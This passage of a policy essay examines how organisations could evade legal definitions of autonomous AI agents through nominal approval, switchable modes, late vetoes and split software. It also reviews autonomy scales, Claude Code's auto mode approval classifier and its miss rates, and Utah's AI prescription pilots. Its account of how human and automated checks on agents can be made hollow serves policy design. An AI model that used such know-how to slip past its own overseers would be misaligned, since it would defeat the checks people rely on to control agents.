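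All these figures come from the company that sells the product. Outside firms tested auto mode itself, but not the people using it. In Apollo Research's tests, auto mode missed 12% of synthetic threats, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The experiments with doctors and data labellers offer independent evidence that reviewers miss a machine's errors, but those reviewers were not supervising agents.

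Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, so software now gives many of the approvals that people used to give. This is a problem for any legal definition of autonomy that depends on human approval. If a company replaced an inattentive clerk who approves its agent's payments with a good automated check, the payments might be safer, but the agent would count as more autonomous under such a definition. The company would then have a reason to keep the clerk, even if the clerk was the weaker safeguard.

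### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed grading agents on a scale instead of classifying them as autonomous or non-autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these scales, groups them by whether they grade how the agent performs tasks, the agent's role towards its user, or the user's role towards the agent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines levels of autonomy by the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. The last column of the table applies these levels to the invoice agent.

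| Level | User's role | What the user does | With invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Clerk asks the agent to check one invoice |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Clerk and agent divide the pile |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Agent asks which suppliers to pay first |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems and signs off important actions | Clerk approves payments |
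| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch | Agent pays everything by itself |

Companies have a reason to game an autonomy level once duties are attached to it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts these five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. A company could then save itself some work by adding an approval button, which may be enough to move an agent from level 5 to level 4. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and they note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money may be about as risky as one that needs none.

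Their definition of a user creates another loophole because the user can be an AI system. In the chain of invoice agents, the agent that sends the money acts only on instructions from the agent that chooses the payments. Graded alone, the sending agent could be level 1, with the choosing agent as its operator, even though the whole chain runs at level 5.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test of how much help an agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. This would expose an agent that asks for approval but goes ahead anyway if nobody answers, since it would finish the tasks alone.

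However, a developer could lower the result by making the agent wait for a click or by withholding a password it needs. The test also partly measures competence, though it is meant to keep that separate. An agent designed to run unattended could get a low level just because it is bad at the tasks, and a developer who helped choose the tasks could pick hard ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body run private tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. This would make it harder to rig the tasks or quietly remove a restraint later, but an approval step that involves no real review could still pass.

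In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents separately on four properties. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity is how many steps and subgoals it can handle, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

One autonomy scale runs from 0 to 5 and adapts the levels for self-driving cars, so it has some of the same weaknesses. At level 2, for example, the person "must remain engaged and be ready to take control at any time". A company can write that requirement into a job description whether or not anyone meets it.

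The efficacy score combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with comprehensive control scores 5 in a physical environment but 4 in a "mediated" one, where it can affect the world only through people. A company could therefore lower the score by having an employee carry out the agent's recommendations. The categories also don't fit the invoice agent well, because a bank transfer is not a simulation, needs no human intermediary and involves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scoring as initial guidance that needs refinement for particular sectors.

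Splitting the invoice agent into four parts would lower the other two scores, goal complexity and generality, if an evaluator graded each part separately rather than the whole chain. The whole agent has to balance fraud checks, due dates and the company's cash, but the part that sends the money has one simple goal and can do only one thing.

Using four scores still makes evasion harder because a design change that lowers some scores may leave others unchanged. Having a clerk approve every payment may lower an agent's autonomy and efficacy scores, but the agent still pursues the same goals across the same range of tasks. Whether this helps depends on how a rule combines the scores. If a rule covered only agents that score highly on all four properties, a developer could escape it by lowering one score, as with China's five-part definition of an autonomous weapon. If one high score were enough,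 the rule could cover a harmless program that plays board games by itself.

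## Writing definitions that are harder to evade

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to look for fraud and suspend payments, and a new law requires testing and record-keeping for autonomous agents. The office could try to stay outside the law by any of the five routes open to a weapons developer:

- **Nominal approval:** a caseworker clicks "confirm" on each suspension without seeing the evidence.
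- **Broad selection:** in January, a manager authorises the agent to suspend anyone it judges to be committing fraud.
- **Switchable mode:** the agent normally asks for approval, but a setting turns that off.
- **Late veto:** the caseworker has ten seconds to cancel a suspension.
- **Split software:** one program scores claimants, and another stops payments to anyone who scores above 80.

Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a similar system with no human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the software accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked. If nobody replied, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case, though the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways. After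 a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but it could keep that promise even if 44% of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

### Defining by capability or by effect

A capability test covers any agent that can act alone in at least one of its settings, whatever its owner intends, so an owner cannot evade it by switching the agent to a mode that requires approval. The test also covers designs with a late veto, because an agent that suspends payments unless someone objects can act without approval. But it does not cover software that needs a click to suspend anyone's payments, even if the person clicking gives the decision little thought. It also misses software split into separate programs if officials assess each one separately, since neither program both decides and acts.

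A legal test based on what a system can do might be too broad. A general-purpose agent with a web browser and a password could suspend benefits, book flights or delete emails, so the test might cover most office software. A drafter could count only the capabilities that the agent's owner or users can switch on without further engineering, but a developer could then leave a capability out and add it later in an update.

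A test based on effect applies to what the software and people do together. The two programs in the benefits office jointly suspend payments, so they would count as one system. The EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning about SCHUFA's credit scores, and CSIS's proposed weapons definition would cover software that commands munitions. If the test also includes a measure of how often the software's output settles the outcome, it can identify cases where human approval is only nominal.

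Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines because failures often come from how they interact. In 2017, the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control by accident. A display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the mistake. People were steering the ship throughout, so it would have passed a test that only required a human at the controls.

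A whole-system test makes it hard to decide what counts as part of the system. The fraud score might draw on tax records, bank data and a file of postal addresses. If every source counted, the tax office could acquire duties for an agent it had never heard of. The law could instead put the duties on the organisation that assembled the system, and give that organisation a right to the information it needs from suppliers.

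### Duties on both sides of the line

Lawmakers can also make the definition matter less. If supervised and unsupervised agents both need testing, logs and incident reports, the benefits office gains very little from the caseworker's click. All five routes stay open, but there is less reason to take them. The US directive on autonomous weapons already follows much of this approach, since most of its requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

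Some recent American bills exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the output, such as a healthcare document. Khan (2026), who surveys this legislation in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, warns that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". Lawmakers could instead require the business to disclose its use of AI and describe the review.

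If shared duties give an office that pays ten good caseworkers the same obligations as one that pays none, the first office has less reason to keep its caseworkers. Some difference in duties should therefore remain, but it should be small enough that nobody redesigns a system just to qualify for the lighter ones.

### What the human is for

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person should do. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it assume that adding a person to an automated process adds the person's strengths. But automation also changes the person's job, often into one that people do badly, such as watching for rare errors.

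They list nine roles a person might play, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, slowing a process down, and simply keeping a job. A person can also be a "stand-in", whose presence suggests that someone has dealt with the risks, or a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame when something goes wrong.

A person's role determines what powers and knowledge they need. A caseworker who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions to claimants must understand how the software reached them but doesn't need the power to overrule it. One whose role is to slow the process down can do so even by waiting idly.

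Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify the role of the person in the system or require designers to declare it. Designers who defend their description well could qualify for lighter regulation, known as a safe harbour. Crootof and colleagues concede that few designers would admit to wanting a liability sponge, a person who is there to take the blame. But even a false declaration is useful, because an inspector can compare it with what the caseworker actually does. The law would still need to specify which roles reduce an organisation's duties. Otherwise, the benefits office could declare a role that is easy to fulfil. Under a rule about who makes the decision, a person should count as the decision-maker only if they can correct the decision.

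### How people can game the measurements

Once the law requires someone to correct errors, it can set conditions for how that person reviews decisions. These conditions mainly make it harder to evade the law through nominal approval or late vetoes, but organisations can game every one of them.

A minimum time per decision is easy to check but can be faked, because a caseworker can open a file, do something else and click "confirm" once the time has passed. An average is worse, because a caseworker who spends an hour on each of ten cases and ten seconds on each of the other 90 still averages more than six minutes. An inspector would learn more from the spread of times, and from whether the caseworker opened the documents that could have revealed a mistake.

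An office can meet a rule about giving reviewers information by attaching 300 pages to every case. It could also add an explanation of the software's reasoning, but this may make the review worse. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and another in which making a model transparent left people worse at spotting its errors. A better rule would require the reviewer to have some evidence that did not come from the software. Khan describes a California bill that would make employers compile their own evidence about a worker before acting on an algorithm's recommendation. An employer could still evade this by looking only for evidence that supports the recommendation, or by using a second program to collect it.

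Managers can punish people for using their formal authority to refuse. Another California bill would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. According to Khan, the bill no longer includes a ban on companies using performance metrics that press workers to accept the model's output. If an inspector counted refusals instead, the office could have caseworkers refuse one trivial case in 20 and let the agent resubmit it the next morning. Counting only refusals that still stand a month later would expose this.

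Token refusals can also do harm. Green notes that European guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human is actually deciding, which encourages people to disagree with the algorithm. But people often disagree in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and more people stayed in jail as a result. A quota of refusals could therefore lead to worse decisions, even if oversight appeared to improve.

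Planting errors, as Anthropic did to test how carefully people review its coding agent, comes closest to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes. But the benefits office could pass such a test by planting absurd errors, such as a claimant born in 1890, or by sending all the invented cases on Mondays, so that caseworkers know when to expect them. Someone outside the office should write the planted cases, preferably using actual mistakes by the office's agent. The results also have to include how many correct cases each caseworker refused, because a caseworker who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

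Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. If a caseworker catches 18 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Catching 180 of 200 narrows the range to roughly 85% to 94%, but at one planted case a day, 200 cases would take most of a working year. Pooling the results of several caseworkers is faster but can hide one who approves everything.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

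Utah has tried a rule that specifies in advance how human review loosens. In a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. It can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
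| 2 | Up to the 500th | Review every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample |

Published accounts differ on the number of physicians and the frequency of sampling. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which relies on the company's description, reports two physicians working independently and a monthly sample of 10%. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

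The pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows changes to the safety protocol only if every party signs, including the state's licensing division. Anyone who wants to loosen review in Utah faster than planned has to ask in writing, unlike the Patriot missile crews, who drifted into automatic mode under pressure. The contract also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

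The measure of agreement is weak because a physician who approved every prescription without looking would produce 100% agreement and help the pilot advance. Nolla Health had reported more than 96% agreement before the launch, already above the 95% threshold. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the company's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The agreement rate would not show whether the physicians were careless, though none of this suggests that they are. The rate would be better evidence if physicians wrote down their own choice before seeing the software's, or if someone planted wrong prescriptions to test whether the physicians caught them.

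The target for adverse events is also weaker than it sounds. If no serious events occur in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with 500 patients it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for drugs that can have fatal side effects.

Utah set higher thresholds for another pilot, in which AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physician agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. A physician who objected to five of the first 250 would keep the pilot from advancing. A stricter threshold requires better software but also puts more pressure on the reviewer to agree.

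Systems do not move past these thresholds automatically. A third company, Doctronic, renews common medicines, and after about three months a medical practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In the pilot's later phases, the AI will decide alone, but the company's physician will "still be listed as the prescriber", according to a pharmacist-side account in Drug Topics (2026). The company accepts that it and its physicians are liable for the results. Even so, under a law that identified the decision-maker by the name on the prescription, every decision would count as a human's.

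### Making the organisation prove it

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore cause harm, in Green's view, by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe and by shifting blame from the officials who bought it to the person who operates it.

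One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the software but let judges consult its scores when sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It then upheld the sentence in question, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not answer the doubts about the score's accuracy.

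In another case, Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective did make a serious mistake, but the chief's department had chosen to give detectives that system.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is slightly overstated. Reviewers in Michigan may have prevented many false accusations, and Green mentions a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the argument about legitimacy does not depend on that claim. A perfect reviewer could correct individual mistakes but could not justify using a system that nobody should have adopted. The reviewer's success might even make such a system harder to oppose.

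Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Drafters can use the same principle in a definition by presuming that an agent is autonomous until its owner proves that the human role is real. The Amsterdam appeal court reasoned similarly when it found that Uber had not proved its reviewers' part in closing drivers' accounts.

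This works against nominal approval and late vetoes, where the owner holds nearly all the evidence. It does not help with split software unless the law also treats the parts as one system. It is also expensive for small organisations, which may find it cheaper to accept the label. An armed force could not publish its evidence, so an independent body with security clearance would have to examine it. Owners can also select their evidence, for example by running four tests and submitting only the best result.

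### Borrowing from tax law

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who follow the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. Britain's Finance Act 2013 contains a general anti-avoidance rule that lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an "abusive" arrangement, roughly one that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable under the tax rules. Congress wrote a related doctrine into the American tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

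A law on AI agents could likewise disregard any human step that makes no real difference to what the agent does. In principle this would close all five routes, including ones that lawmakers had not foreseen. But drafters should not copy the American test of purpose, because a developer who added real human control only to avoid a review would fail it.

An anti-avoidance rule creates uncertainty, since a company may not know whether the rule covers its arrangement until someone challenges it. Britain limits this uncertainty by making the tax authority prove abuse and by having an independent panel give its opinion on what is reasonable. Few countries have anything similar for AI, and a military service that classifies its own weapons would be judging its own arrangements. An anti-avoidance rule is therefore better as a backup to a clear definition than as a replacement for one.

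### One clause in three versions

The versions below combine these methods. Each begins, "The duties in this law apply to". A "significant action" is one that could seriously harm someone's safety, rights or finances.

1. "... an AI agent intended to choose and carry out significant actions without human involvement."
2. "... an AI agent that can, in any available setting, choose and carry out a significant action that no person has approved individually beforehand."
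3. Version 2, followed by: "Parts that work together count as one agent, whoever owns them. An approval counts only if the organisation using the agent proves, from records and independent tests, that its reviewers have the evidence, time and authority to refuse, and that they catch most serious errors. A human step that makes no real difference to the outcome does not count, whatever its form."

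The table tests each version against the benefits office's five designs.

| Design | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker confirms without seeing the evidence | Escapes | Escapes | Covered |
| Manager gives a standing authorisation | Escapes | Covered | Covered |
| A setting turns approval off | Escapes | Covered | Covered |
| Caseworker has ten seconds to cancel | Escapes | Covered | Covered |
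| Separate programs score claimants and stop payments | Probably escapes | Probably escapes | Covered |

Version 1 fails because "intended" lets the office rely on its plans, and "involvement" can mean almost anything. Version 2 rules out the standing authorisation, because nobody has approved the suspensions individually, and the veto, because it is not prior approval. But the office can still evade version 2 by using a caseworker who approves suspensions without reviewing them, or by dividing the software.

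The last sentence of version 3 covers an office that stops using a "confirm" button and has the caseworker type in each suspension on the software's advice. The office could still argue about what counts as significant. It might repeatedly delay payments by a week instead of suspending them. It could also dispute whether its reviewers catch "most" serious errors, since "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and a regulator would have to set a figure. Version 3 is harder to evade largely because it gives more work to testers, regulators and courts.

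### The case for narrower rules and looser wording

A broad definition can make a regulator less effective. Suppose companies use 5,000 AI agents, 100 of them dangerous, and the regulator can examine 500 a year. A narrow definition covers 400 agents, including 60 dangerous ones, and the regulator can examine all 400. A broad definition covers all 5,000. If the regulator picks 500 of those at random, it will find about ten dangerous agents, and the owners of the 4,900 harmless ones will have paid for tests and paperwork.

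The regulator could avoid this by asking most owners for a one-page entry in a register and examining only the agents that could do the most damage. That is probably the best answer, but it would give owners a reason to understate the damage their agents could do.

Broad rules could also protect human involvement where it does no good. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to put humans in the loop despite considerable evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Version 3 partly meets this objection because it does not ban unsupervised agents or require a human reviewer. An office whose software outperforms its caseworkers can run it unsupervised if it accepts the label and the duties, but it may keep the caseworkers if those duties are heavy.

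The argument for flexible wording in weapons rules also applies to agents. A minimum review time of five minutes per file would be absurd for an agent that handles 50,000 small refunds a day, while a requirement for "meaningful review" can apply even to systems that nobody has built yet. But Khan found American bills calling for "oversight", "significant oversight", "affirmative review" and "intervention", and an organisation can interpret such words to suit itself.

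A required catch rate for planted errors stays useful longer than a minimum review time, because it applies however the reviewer works, not only when a person reads a file. Lawmakers could put the general standard in the law and make each organisation commit to its own figures before it starts, subject to a regulator's approval. Utah's pilots work roughly this way, with a threshold of 95% agreement for acne creams and 98% or more for psychiatric medicines.
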